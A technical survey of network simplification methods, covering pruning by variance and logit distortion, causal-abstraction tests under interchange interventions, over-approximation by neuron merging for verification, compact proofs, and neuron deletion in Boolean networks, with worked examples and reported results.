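If the slope is zero on every input and the curvature is the same for all inputs and all neurons, the best constant is the plain average. The damage is then proportional to the variance of the activation, so the formula reproduces the method in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025), which removes the neurons with the lowest variance and folds their averages into the next layer. Berisha et al. argue that variance is the optimal criterion because it equals the expected squared error of replacing an activation with its average. This is correct for the error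 in the neuron itself, but the same error affects later neurons more if the neuron's weights into them are large.

Asiaee's logit-distortion score takes these weights into account. Logits are the scores that a classifier assigns to the classes before converting them into probabilities. If the pruned layer feeds the logits directly, replacing a_j with its average changes them by W_j times the difference. The average squared size of this change is

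Var(a_j) · ‖W_j‖²,

where ‖W_j‖² is the sum of the squared outgoing weights. In the example, both neurons have a variance of ¼, so variance cannot choose between them. Their logit-distortion scores are ¼ for a₁ and 1 for a₂, so the score correctly removes a₁. Computing it requires no labels. In earlier layers it measures only the effect on the next layer, because a change there can switch later ReLU neurons on or off.

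The error from removing several neurons together can differ from the sum of their individual scores. Removing both neurons in the example fixes z at 0, while the original network gives 1.5 or −1.5, so the squared error is 2.25. The two scores add up to only 1.25, which is too low because the two errors always have the same sign. The total distortion therefore has to be measured on the smaller network after all replacements.

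### A guarantee that depends on the margin

Asiaee also derives a lower bound on IIA, called the margin certificate. Let D be the average squared distance between the logits of the two networks under the same interventions, with the squared differences added up over all classes. The margin is the gap between the original network's highest logit and its second highest. Let γ be a positive number that the margin never falls below for any input and intervention in the test. Then

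IIA ≥ 1 − 4D/γ².

The smaller network can choose a different class only if another logit overtakes the one that was highest, which cannot happen if every logit moves by less than γ/2. Since the average squared distance is D, some logit moves by γ/2 or more in at most a fraction D/(γ/2)² = 4D/γ² of interventions. With D = 0.01 and γ = 1, the two networks agree on at least 96 per cent of interventions.

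The certificate is somewhat loose even in this favourable case. Swapping the order of two logits that are γ apart requires squared changes that add up to at least γ²/2, so the same reasoning supports the stronger bound 1 − 2D/γ², which gives 98 per cent. The certificate is also easy to misapply, because D is the sum of the squared differences over classes, not their average. If the average over ten classes is 0.01, then D is 0.1, and the guarantee for γ = 1 is 60 per cent instead of 96.

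The main limitation is the assumption about the margin. At a decision boundary the two highest logits are equal, so the margin is zero and a tiny distortion can change the answer. For D = 0.01, the guarantee falls to zero at γ = 0.2 and is negative, and so uninformative, below that. A more general version of the certificate allows some low margins by subtracting the share of cases that have them. If 10 per cent of cases have a margin of 1 or less, the guarantee for D = 0.01 is 100 − 10 − 4 = 86 per cent.

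Swaps also push the network towards its decision boundaries. In the example, the margin is 1.5 on both ordinary inputs if we treat "no" as a second logit fixed at 0. Swapping a₂ makes the two neurons disagree and shrinks the margin to 0.5. Removing a₁ gives D = ¼, so the certificate guarantees 56 per cent agreement on ordinary inputs. With swaps, its lower bound is a meaningless −300 per cent, although the actual IIA is 100 per cent.

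The difference D, by contrast, stays the same under swaps when the pruned layer feeds the logits directly and the replacements are constants, because the retained neurons then contribute equally to both networks and cancel out. A smaller network of this kind can match the original's ordinary answers and still fail under swaps, but only because the swaps leave smaller margins.

The guarantee covers only the distribution of inputs and interventions for which D and γ hold. Asiaee tested a mild change of distribution by computing the scores from classes 0 to 4 and testing on all classes. With 2,000 sample inputs, the KL divergence between the two networks' class probabilities, which is zero if they are identical, was 0.480 for logit distortion and 0.599 for variance. This suggests that logit distortion depends less on the sample, but the test doesn't show how either score performs on inputs unlike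 any in the data. Asiaee also warns against treating a reduced network as evidence of safety when the validation data are too narrow.

### The rescaling test

The scale of a ReLU neuron's activation is arbitrary. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activation ten times as large on every input, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then leaves the next layer's input unchanged. The network still computes the same function, but the variance of the neuron's activation is a hundred times higher. A sound method for choosing neurons should choose the same ones before and after this change.

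Multiplying a₁ by 10 in the example raises its variance by a factor of 100 but leaves its logit distortion unchanged, because its squared outgoing weight shrinks by the same factor. The output becomes z = 0.1a₁ + 2a₂ − 1.5 with a₁ = 10x. The variances are now 25 for a₁ and ¼ for a₂, so variance-based pruning removes a₂, the neuron that determines the decision. Asiaee proves that if no neuron in a layer has zero variance, rescaling can put the variances in any order, so whoever chooses the scaling can make variance-based pruning keep any neurons they like.

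Asiaee tested this on an MNIST digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. He selected 256 neurons to keep in the second hidden layer, then multiplied each neuron in that layer by a random factor and selected 256 again. The overlap between the two selections is the number of neurons kept both times divided by the number kept at least once. Two random halves of a layer share about a quarter of its neurons and together cover about three quarters, so their overlap is about one third.

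The overlap was 1.000 for logit distortion. For variance, it was 0.451 with factors between 0.1 and 10 and 0.401 with factors between 0.01 and 100. A revised version of the paper reports an overlap of about 0.35 for variance, barely above chance. With the wider range of factors, the IIA of variance-based pruning fell from 0.776 to 0.592, while the IIA of pruning by logit distortion stayed at 0.78. Random pruning scored 0.554.

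A score can pass the rescaling test and still select neurons poorly. A score that weights the variance by curvature also chose the same neurons every time, but its IIA was 0.735, lower than that of plain variance on the network before rescaling. The rescaling factors were artificial, so the results don't show that variance fails on trained networks that haven't been rescaled. Without rescaling, the difference in IIA between variance and logit distortion was not statistically significant.

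Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, found the same weakness in magnitude pruning, which removes the individual weights closest to zero. When they randomly rescaled the neurons of a trained ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, magnitude pruning selected different weights and test accuracy dropped sharply. Their alternative scores each weight by taking every path from the network's input to its output that passes through that weight, multiplying the absolute weights along each path, and adding up the products. Rescaling a neuron leaves each product unchanged, so the method still selects the same weights.

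Their score also guarantees that, if every input value is between -1 and 1, the pruned network's output differs from the original's by at most the sum of the removed weights' scores. This bound holds for every such input, as do the bounds for merging neurons in verification, whereas Asiaee's D is an average. However, it applies only to ordinary outputs, not to outputs under interventions on internal neurons.

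### Accuracy stays the same while IIA falls

What happens in the example with two neurons also happens in trained networks. In Asiaee's MNIST experiments, each swap replaces a random half of the retained activations for one image with those for a second image. The removed neurons keep their values for the first image in the original network and are constants in the smaller one. The table shows averages over ten training runs, with 2,000 swaps in each.

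| Neurons kept (of 512) | Selection by | Test accuracy | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | logit distortion | 0.981 | 0.952 |
| 384 | variance | 0.981 | 0.951 |
| 256 | logit distortion | 0.980 | 0.782 |
| 256 | variance | 0.979 | 0.776 |

Removing another 128 neurons reduces accuracy by almost nothing, but it raises the share of swaps on which the networks disagree from about 5 to 22 per cent. On an ordinary image, the retained neurons usually provide enough evidence for the correct digit. When half of them carry evidence for another digit, the removed neurons can determine which digit the original network chooses, but the smaller network no longer has them.

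Bleher's objection to combinations of activations that no input produces also applies to these swaps. Failures under these swaps don't matter if the smaller network is only used to classify ordinary images, but they do matter if someone uses it to predict how changing a neuron would affect the original network.

The swaps are also less demanding than they could be. They never set a removed neuron to a new value, because the smaller network has no corresponding variable. Asiaee's test therefore only partly covers the omitted variables, although Méloux and colleagues found that intervening on them is essential.

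The adding network had perfect accuracy but a very low IIA. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a milder case, a network that is correct on all four combinations of two truth values. The proposed causal model has two internal variables, and each can be tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs, for a total of 32 swaps. The network and the causal model give different outputs on six of these swaps, so the IIA is 81.25 per cent.

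Asiaee also trained a network on a logical formula that is true when exactly one of "x₁ and x₂" and "x₃ or x₄" is true. With 16 of 64 neurons kept, pruning by logit distortion gave higher accuracy than pruning by variance (0.987 against 0.951) but slightly lower IIA (0.814 against 0.827). Choosing by accuracy would therefore have selected the method with lower IIA, although the difference in IIA is small compared with the variation between training runs. Because the formula is known, this task could have shown whether any retained neurons represent "x₁ and x₂" or "x₃ or x₄", but the reported measures only compare the smaller network with the larger one.

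### Replacements that fail together

The second-order formula sets each constant as if no other neuron were replaced, so the constants can be far off when we replace many neurons at once. Suppose the loss would be lowest if a certain logit were 1 higher on every input, and ten neurons feed it with a weight of 1 each. If we replace one of them, the formula sets its constant 1 above its average activation, which corrects the logit. If we replace all ten, each constant makes the full correction and the logit ends up 9 too high. Replacing neurons with their average activations avoids this problem, because the average input to the next layer stays the same however many neurons we replace.

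Asiaee measured how strongly neurons interact in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The calculation uses a table of curvatures, in which the diagonal entries represent the effects of single neurons and the other entries represent interactions between pairs. In random blocks of 32 neurons, the off-diagonal entries had 0.849 times the overall size of the table, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Interactions that the method ignores therefore made up roughly 72 per cent of the sum of squares.

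Pruning this network's layer before the output from 256 neurons to 128, with separately fitted constants, gave an IIA of 0.584. Pruning in two rounds, first to 192 neurons and then to 128, and recomputing the constants in between raised it to 0.614. This confirms that interactions cause some of the damage, but the pruned and original networks still disagreed on nearly four swaps in ten, so the pruned network hardly qualifies as a causal abstraction of the original.

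Affine replacements should in theory do better than constants, because they can use information in the retained neurons about the removed ones. On MNIST with only 64 neurons kept, using 16 retained neurons to approximate each removed one raised IIA by 0.05 and accuracy by 0.06 compared with constants. But it increased the KL divergence by 1.18, so the class probabilities matched the original network's less well. On CIFAR-10, with half the neurons kept, the affine variant reached an IIA of only about 0.265. Choosing the neurons for the approximation at random worked as well as choosing those most correlated with the removed neuron.

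The small network from earlier shows why a good fit can make a simplified model less accurate under interventions. Since a₁ always equals a₂, we can replace a₁ with a₂ and get z = 3a₂ − 1.5. Unlike the constant replacement, this matches the original's output exactly on both inputs. But if we run the network on input 0 and set a₂ to its value on input 1, the original gives 0.5, the constant version gives 1, and the affine version gives 1.5. The affine version's error is 1, twice the constant version's, because replacing a₁ with a₂ makes the intervention change both terms. In the original, a₁ and a₂ each copy the input and neither influences the other, so this extra effect of a₂ is an artefact of the replacement.

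### Accuracy after fine-tuning

People who prune networks for speed usually fine-tune the smaller network, meaning they train it a little further, and then report its accuracy. This is the right measure for their purpose, but it is weak evidence of whether the smaller network is a valid model of the original. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, Asiaee found that even randomly pruned networks recover their accuracy after fine-tuning. The affine variant's accuracy had been close to chance before fine-tuning.

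Berisha and colleagues show how much fine-tuning can hide. They used three methods to prune DeiT-Small, an image-recognition transformer that scores 79.70 per cent on ImageNet, to the same size. One of the methods, SNIP, selects connections by how sensitive the loss is to them.

| Selection by | Accuracy right after pruning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 4.05% | 76.55% |
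| SNIP | 52.39% | 77.27% |
| Variance | 64.44% | 78.62% |

Fine-tuning shrank a gap of 60 percentage points to 2, even though magnitude pruning had destroyed nearly all of the network's ability to recognise images. Fine-tuning changes the remaining weights, so the result is no longer the original network with some neurons held constant. Its accuracy shows what a network of that size can relearn from a given starting point. Berisha and colleagues also fine-tune by distillation, which trains the smaller network to reproduce the original's outputs. Agreement between the two networks' outputs then results from the new training and is not evidence that pruning preserved the computation.

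Which neurons are pruned can still matter for performance. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) compared selective with random pruning in language models specialised for particular tasks. Selective pruning retained more performance in every model and at every level of pruning, although the comparison used only two random selections. The paper measured performance after pruning, so it does not contradict the finding that fine-tuning can remove most of the difference. Its results are still a reason not to assume that random pruning is generally harmless.

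Asiaee's evidence comes from one author's experiments, mostly on small image classifiers and on the layer just before the output, where the mathematics is simplest. The paper extends the formulas to attention heads, which transformers use to pass information between words, but its main experiments do not test that extension. It is therefore still unclear whether pruning can produce valid causal models of large language models. Anyone who tests this should run the swaps before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the earlier IIA no longer applies and the fine-tuned network needs its own comparison with the original.

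## Merging neurons for verification, and counterexamples that are not real

A pruned network can err in either direction: its output may be too high on one input and too low on another. Someone who wants to prove that a network's output never exceeds a threshold needs a smaller network that errs only upwards. If the smaller network's output is at least as high as the original's on every input and still never exceeds the threshold, the original can't exceed it either. A smaller network M with this property is an over-approximation of the original network N:

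N(x) ≤ M(x) for every input x under consideration.

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a property. It either proves that no input in the range violates the property or returns a counterexample, an input that does. This problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so verifying a smaller network can save a lot of time.

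*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) obtains over-approximations by merging neurons. The method was tested on ACAS Xu, a system of 45 networks that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and the system follows the one with the lowest score. When the other aircraft is far away, "clear of conflict" should always have the lowest score. One can express this property as a threshold by adding a neuron for each of the other four scores s that computes ReLU(c − s), where c is the score for "clear of conflict". The sum of these neurons exceeds zero exactly when some other advice has a lower score.

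### How to merge without lowering the output

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x).

Raising either neuron's activation raises the output. To merge them, we give the new neuron the larger of the two incoming weights, which is 2, and the sum of the two outgoing weights, which is 1 + 1 = 2. The result is

y′ = 2·ReLU(2x).

The new neuron is at least as active as each of the old ones, and it takes over both their connections to the output, so y′ is never below y. At x = 1, the original network gives 3 and the merged network gives 4.

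If raising a neuron's activation lowers the output, the merged neuron must be no more active than the ones it replaces, so we take the smaller incoming weight. For example, merging the two neurons in 5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) gives 5 − 2·ReLU(x). At x = 1, the merged network outputs 3 and the original outputs 2.

Many neurons raise the output along one path and lower it along another. Elboher and colleagues first split each such neuron into copies with the same incoming weights and divide the outgoing connections among them, so that each copy either only raises or only lowers the output. They also separate positive from negative outgoing weights, so one neuron can become four, each of a different type. The split network computes the same function as the original. They then merge only neurons of the same type within a layer, so each hidden layer can shrink to four neurons or fewer.

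Splitting can also make the merged network much less accurate. Let a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(2x) both feed two neurons b and c with weights of 1, and let the output be b − c. In the original network, b and c are always equal, so the output is zero. After splitting, one copy of a₁ and a₂ feeds b and another feeds c. For positive x, merging the first pair of copies upwards gives b = 4x and merging the second pair downwards gives c = 2x, so the output is now 2x. The error arises because merging raises the combined input from a₁ and a₂ on one path and lowers it on the other, whereas both paths receive the same values in the original.

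Taking the larger weight raises a neuron's activation only if the incoming value isn't negative. Elboher and colleagues mention this in an example where the incoming values come from ReLU neurons and so are never negative. The network's inputs may be negative, though. If a network computes ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−2x) for x between −1 and 0, the larger weight is −1 and the merged network computes 2·ReLU(−x). At x = −1 the merged network gives 2 but the original gives 3, so the merged network is not an over-approximation. Shifting the inputs so that they start at zero avoids the problem, provided the merged neuron also gets the larger of the two biases.

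### Checking a counterexample

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 3.5 in the first example. The verifier checks the merged network and returns x = 1, where y′ = 4. We run the original network on x = 1 and get y = 3, so the counterexample is spurious. This check takes one run of the original network, however long the verifier took to find the input.

| Property to prove | Merged network (at most 4) | Original network (at most 3) | Outcome |
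|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 4.5 | holds | holds | proved |
| y ≤ 3.5 | fails for x above 0.875 | holds | every counterexample is spurious |
| y ≤ 2.5 | fails for x above 0.625 | fails for x above 0.833 | depends on the input returned |

In the last row, the verifier might return x = 0.7, where the merged network gives 2.8 and the original gives 2.1. This counterexample is spurious, even though the original network does violate the property at another input. A spurious counterexample therefore shows only that the merged network is too coarse to determine whether the property holds.

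The next step is refinement, which takes a neuron back out of a merged group. The refined network is larger, and its output lies between those of the original and the merged network. The verifier then tries again, and the two steps repeat until it proves the property or finds a counterexample that also holds in the original. This procedure is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes its origin in model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software. Researchers also use counterexamples to refine automata extracted from recurrent networks.

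The counterexample helps to choose which neuron to take out. Consider

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.9x) + ReLU(2x),

which is at most 4.9 for x between 0 and 1. Merging all three neurons gives 3·ReLU(2x), which reaches 6. If the threshold is 5.5, x = 1 is a spurious counterexample. For each original neuron, Elboher and colleagues multiply the change in an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's activation on the counterexample, and they take out the neuron with the largest product. Here the products are 1 for the first neuron, 0.01 for the second and 0 for the third. With the first neuron separate again, the network is ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(2x), which is at most 5. This proves the property with two neurons instead of three.

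The errors can be much larger in networks with more layers. In an example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), a small network gives −6 on the input (3, 1), the merged version gives 6, and a partly refined version gives 1. If the output had to stay below 3, this input would be a spurious counterexample in the merged version, and the partial refinement would remove it.

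The loop always ends if the verifier does, because there are only finitely many merges to undo. Once they are all undone, the network computes the same function as the original and can't produce a spurious counterexample, but the merging has gained nothing. In the example with two neurons and a threshold of 3.5, the first refinement already restores the original network. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) calls such a scheme useful only if it reaches a conclusion before every merge is undone. Elboher and colleagues' method can end up worse off than if it had never merged neurons, because the fully refined network still contains all the copies from the initial splitting. That network can have four times as many neurons as the original, and the verifier has already spent time on every smaller version.

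### Speed and size

Elboher and colleagues combined their method with Marabou, an existing verifier, and compared the combination with Marabou alone. They used 90 queries about ACAS Xu's intended behaviour and 900 about robustness, meaning whether a small change to the input can change the advice. Each query had a time limit of 20 hours. The median times cover only queries that both versions solved.

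| | Intended behaviour (90) | Robustness (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average size of final network (originally 310 neurons) | 385 | 104.4 |

Merging was far faster when it worked, but on the robustness queries it failed to finish 88 more times than Marabou alone. On the first set, the final networks were on average larger than the originals, because splitting had raised the number of hidden neurons from 300 to as many as 1,200. They were still easier to verify, which the researchers attribute to the many neurons that remained merged. To their surprise, starting with four neurons per layer and refining was almost always faster than merging only until a sample input violated the property.

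Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, got less favourable results when they tested this method on ACAS Xu robustness queries with a one-hour limit. On the queries it solved, the final networks averaged between 684 and 887 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in the originals. Elboher and colleagues probably had easier queries, because they chose inputs where the best advice was far ahead of the second best and checked only whether those two could swap places. The saving therefore depends heavily on how close the original network comes to violating the property.

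Liu and colleagues' own method splits each neuron into at most two copies, because the sign of the outgoing weights turns out not to matter once the copies are sorted by their effect on the output. It can also freeze a neuron, replacing it with the highest value it can reach, or the lowest if the neuron lowers the output. Asiaee's pruning also replaces neurons with constants, but typical values such as averages don't guarantee an over-approximation. Freezing the first neuron in our example at its maximum of 1 gives

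y″ = 1 + ReLU(2x),

which is at most 3. This proves y ≤ 3.5 with one hidden neuron, the same size as the merged network that failed. The frozen network is exact at x = 1 but too high at x = 0, where it gives 1 instead of 0. The merged network is exact at x = 0 and furthest off at x = 1, the only region that matters for this property.

Liu and colleagues also found that refinement can't undo merges in an arbitrary order. Suppose neurons A and B feed neurons C and D in the next layer, with weights of 1 from A to C and from B to D, and 0 otherwise. Merging C and D first takes the maximum of the weights from each earlier neuron, which is 1 for both A and B, and merging A and B then adds these to give a weight of 2. Merging A and B first adds the weights into each later neuron, which gives 1 for both C and D, and merging C and D then takes the maximum, which is 1. The same groups can therefore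 produce different networks, and undoing a merge out of order may produce a network that is no longer an over-approximation. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues record which merges depend on which others and undo a merge only when no remaining merge depends on it.

Liu and colleagues' final networks averaged 210 to 271 hidden neurons, and Elboher and colleagues' method took 13 to 28 times as long as theirs. When input values could change by up to 0.04, Liu and colleagues' method solved 886 of 900 queries, while two versions of the older method solved 327 and 233. On an image classifier with 600 hidden neurons, the verifier Planet solved one of 48 queries alone and 21 with Liu and colleagues' method. But on the easiest set of MNIST queries, their method slowed the verifier Marabou from an average of 60 seconds to 100.

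### Proofs that a separate program can check

Verifiers can contain bugs, so some of them output a proof that a simpler, independent program can check. These proofs can be very large, and existing tools cannot produce them for merged networks. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof in two parts, one showing that the merged network has the desired property and the other that it over-approximates the original. A real counterexample needs no such proof, because anyone can check it by running the original network on it.

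The paper builds the smaller network with a method from CORA, a verification toolbox, that removes neurons and adds the range of their possible contributions to the next layer's bias. In the running example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the output becomes a range from ReLU(2x) to ReLU(2x) + 1, which contains the original output for every x. The second part of the proof can then check, layer by layer, that each range is wide enough. This check would also catch the faulty merge with negative inputs, because there is no valid proof that a network giving 2 over-approximates one giving 3. The paper describes work in progress and has no experiments, so the expected reduction in proof size is untested.

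### What a safety proof leaves unexplained

An over-approximation can have artefacts, such as outputs above the threshold that the original never produces, but it cannot miss a violation of an upper bound. It can miss a violation of a lower bound. Suppose we want to show that the output of the first example is at least 3.5 at x = 1. The merged network gives 4 and passes, but the original gives 3. The error goes unnoticed because the merged network produces no counterexample to check. Proving a lower bound requires a network whose output never exceeds the original's, which one can build by swapping the maximums and minimums.

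A merged network also provides very little information about how the original works, and a proof obtained from it concerns only the original's outputs. For example, a "network" that outputs 3 for every input over-approximates the first example and proves y ≤ 3.5, although it contains no computation. Merging combines neurons because they push the output in the same direction and have similar incoming weights, regardless of what they represent. The merged network fails as a causal model even without an intervention, because it outputs 4x where the original outputs 3x.

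The same kind of reasoning can support claims about a network's interior if the property being verified concerns the interior. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an observation about which words a transformer's attention heads draw on most for one input. Such an observation may fail after a tiny change to that input. The method tracks a set that contains every possible internal state as the input varies within fixed limits, so it can certify that the observation holds for all inputs within those limits, but not for inputs outside them.

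### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to measure how good an explanation of a network is. Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a very long time and requires no understanding of the network. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to prove a similar figure with less computation. An explanation is therefore scored on the length of the proof it makes possible and the accuracy that the proof guarantees.

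The 151 networks are small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They learned to pay more attention to larger numbers and to copy whatever they attend to. Each proof combines a program that computes a lower bound from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights. A proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The table shows averages over all 151 networks.

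| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Separate the paths for attending, for copying and straight to the output | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how each path works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. It considers only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses them to derive a bound for all others. The third is shorter still but guarantees much less, because the explanation isn't entirely accurate and the proof has to assume the worst about everything it leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case treatment pessimal ablation. It follows the same principle as freezing a neuron at its highest value, but uses the values that hurt accuracy most.

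A rough calculation shows how much assuming the worst case can weaken a proof. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so on the sequence 20, 19, 19, 19 about 53 per cent of the network's attention goes to the 20 and 47 per cent to the three 19s together. With the average strength of copying, the score for 20 is then only about 1.5 above the score for 19. The direct path from input to output adds values of about 2.5 in size, which the explanation treats as noise. These values hardly affect accuracy in practice, but a proof that uses only their size has to allow for the possibility that they favour 19 by enough to outweigh that lead.

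These allowances add up. If ten components can each shift a score by 0.3 in an unknown direction, random shifts largely cancel and typically total about 1, but the worst case is 3. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of errors without known structure as the main obstacle to short proofs. This accumulation also makes a weak bound hard to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong, or it may describe the main computation correctly but leave out many small contributions that do no harm in practice.

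A strong bound is easier to interpret when its proof is short. Across 102 ways of constructing the proof, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. A merged network can be useful even if it computes its outputs differently from the original, but in these proofs a misleading explanation makes either the proof longer or the bound looser. The bound covers only an average over inputs, so it can't replace a proof that an output never crosses a threshold.

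Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend compact proofs as a way to compare explanations from any method that describes causal mechanisms. They cite two research groups that published seemingly valid but incompatible explanations of the same network. Scoring both explanations by the proofs they support would give a reason to prefer one. They say nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

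Until recently, researchers also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate one from a crosscoder, a trained dictionary of features that reconstructs the activations of several layers at once. The proof bounds the reconstruction error layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error in that layer,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2, an error of 0.01 can grow to about 10 after ten layers. Part of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron, while the proof treats each neuron as if it responded to its strongest feature alone. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total on average. Penalising the other features during the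 crosscoder's training raised this to 80 per cent and made the reconstruction about 20 per cent worse. The resulting bounds are informative for single layers of neurons but still guarantee nothing about the model as a whole.

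## Removing one neuron from a recurrent network, and the cycles this creates

Removing a neuron by substitution does not change what a feedforward network computes, but it can change the long-run behavior of a recurrent network. Each neuron in a recurrent network takes one time step to pass on a signal, so removing a neuron also removes a delay. The smaller network may then have cycles of states that the original lacks.

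### On/off neurons and how they update

A Boolean network is a set of variables, each either on (1) or off (0), with a rule for each that computes its next value from the current values. In a threshold Boolean network, each variable switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, so the whole is a recurrent network of on/off neurons. Schwieger and Tonello (2023), in *Reduction for asynchronous Boolean networks*, give an example with three variables:

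u′ = NOT u, v′ = u, w′ = majority(u, NOT v, w),

where a prime marks the next value. Neuron u switches at every update, v copies u, and w takes the value that at least two of its three inputs have. If u and NOT v agree, w therefore copies u, and if they disagree, w keeps its own value.

Each rule is a threshold neuron:

- u switches on if 0.5 − u > 0
- v switches on if u − 0.5 > 0
- w switches on if u − v + w − 0.5 > 0

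The last line holds because NOT v equals 1 − v, so at least two of the inputs are on exactly when u + (1 − v) + w is at least 2.

The rules do not specify when each neuron updates. Under synchronous updating, all neurons update at once, as in an ordinary recurrent network. Under asynchronous updating, one neuron updates at a time, in any order, so a state can have several possible successors. An attractor is a set of states that the network never leaves once inside, and that contains no smaller set with the same property. An attractor with a single state is called a fixed point, and one with several states is called a cyclic attractor.

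### Deleting the neuron in the middle

Neuron v only relays u to w, so it looks like an obvious candidate for removal. Substituting its rule into the rule for w gives

w′ = majority(u, NOT u, w) = w.

At any time, exactly one of u and NOT u is on, so they cancel and w never changes. The reduced network has two rules, u′ = NOT u and w′ = w. The table compares the two networks over one synchronous step from each of the eight states.

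| Start (u, v, w) | Original's next state | Original's next (u, w) | Reduced network's next (u, w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | **(1, 1)** |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | **(0, 0)** |
| (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
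| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Under synchronous updating, the original network always reaches its only attractor, the cycle (1, 0, 0) ↔ (0, 1, 1), within two steps. If we ignore v, this cycle becomes (1, 0) ↔ (0, 1). The reduced network instead has two cycles, (0, 0) ↔ (1, 0) and (0, 1) ↔ (1, 1). Neither matches the original cycle, because w never switches in the reduced network but switches at every step of the original cycle.

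Under asynchronous updating, the original can go round the following loop, changing one neuron at each step:

The network cycles through six states: (0, 0, 0) → (1, 0, 0) → (1, 0, 1) → (1, 1, 1) → (0, 1, 1) → (0, 1, 0) → (0, 0, 0).

The two remaining states lie on detours from this loop, (1, 0, 0) → (1, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) → (0, 0, 1) → (1, 0, 1). Every state can therefore reach every other, so all eight form a single attractor. The reduced network has two attractors, one with w off and one with w on, and cannot move between them.

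The cause in both cases is the lost delay. Neuron v holds the value that u had when v last updated. Under synchronous updating, u alternates, so from the second state onwards v is always the opposite of u. Then NOT v equals u, and w copies u. The substitution assumes that v equals u, which is exactly what never happens once the network is running. An exact substitution would have to keep track of time:

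w(t + 1) = majority(u(t), NOT u(t − 1), w(t)).

This rule needs the previous value of u, so a network without v would have to store that value somewhere else.

Deleting v by plain substitution is reasonable if v updates much faster than the other neurons and always catches up with u before any of them updates. Tonello and Paulevé (2024) explain in *Phenotype control and elimination of variables in Boolean networks* why synchronous updating is especially unsuitable for this substitution. The reduced network keeps every transition that starts from a state in which the deleted neuron already has the value its rule prescribes. Under asynchronous updating, the original network can always reach such a state by updating that neuron alone, but under synchronous updating, u changes at the same time as v, so v may never catch up.

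### A starting state that exposes the error

The reduced network gives the wrong result when the original starts at (1, 0, 0) and only w is updated. In the original, the three inputs to w are u = 1, NOT v = 1 and w = 0, so w switches on. In the reduced network, which starts from the corresponding state (1, 0), w must stay off.

This test works only because v has not yet updated to match u. If a tester first lets v settle, which seems a natural way to prepare the network, v starts equal to u and the two networks agree on every update. Random starting states are not much better, because the networks agree on six of the eight rows in the table. The other two rows are the two states between which the original alternates forever, so the original produces them by itself.

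Holding a neuron at a fixed value can also hide the error. Tonello and Paulevé prove that holding a retained neuron at a fixed value and then deleting v gives the same reduced network as deleting v first and then holding the neuron. With u held at 1, both the original and the reduced network can settle with w either off or on, so their lists of possible resting states agree. The difference appears only when we follow both networks from a particular starting state. Under synchronous updating with u held at 1, the original goes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) and stays there with w on, while in the reduced network w stays off.

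The result does not cover interventions on the deleted neuron, v. If we hold v at 0, w switches on the first time it updates while u is on, and then stays on. The reduced network cannot predict this because it has no variable for v.

### What deletion preserves

Removing a neuron v preserves the network's fixed points. At a fixed point, v already has the value given by its rule, so replacing v with the rule changes nothing. Schwieger and Tonello state that the fixed points of the original and reduced networks correspond one to one, provided that v does not feed itself. This holds however the neurons update, because no neuron would change at a fixed point.

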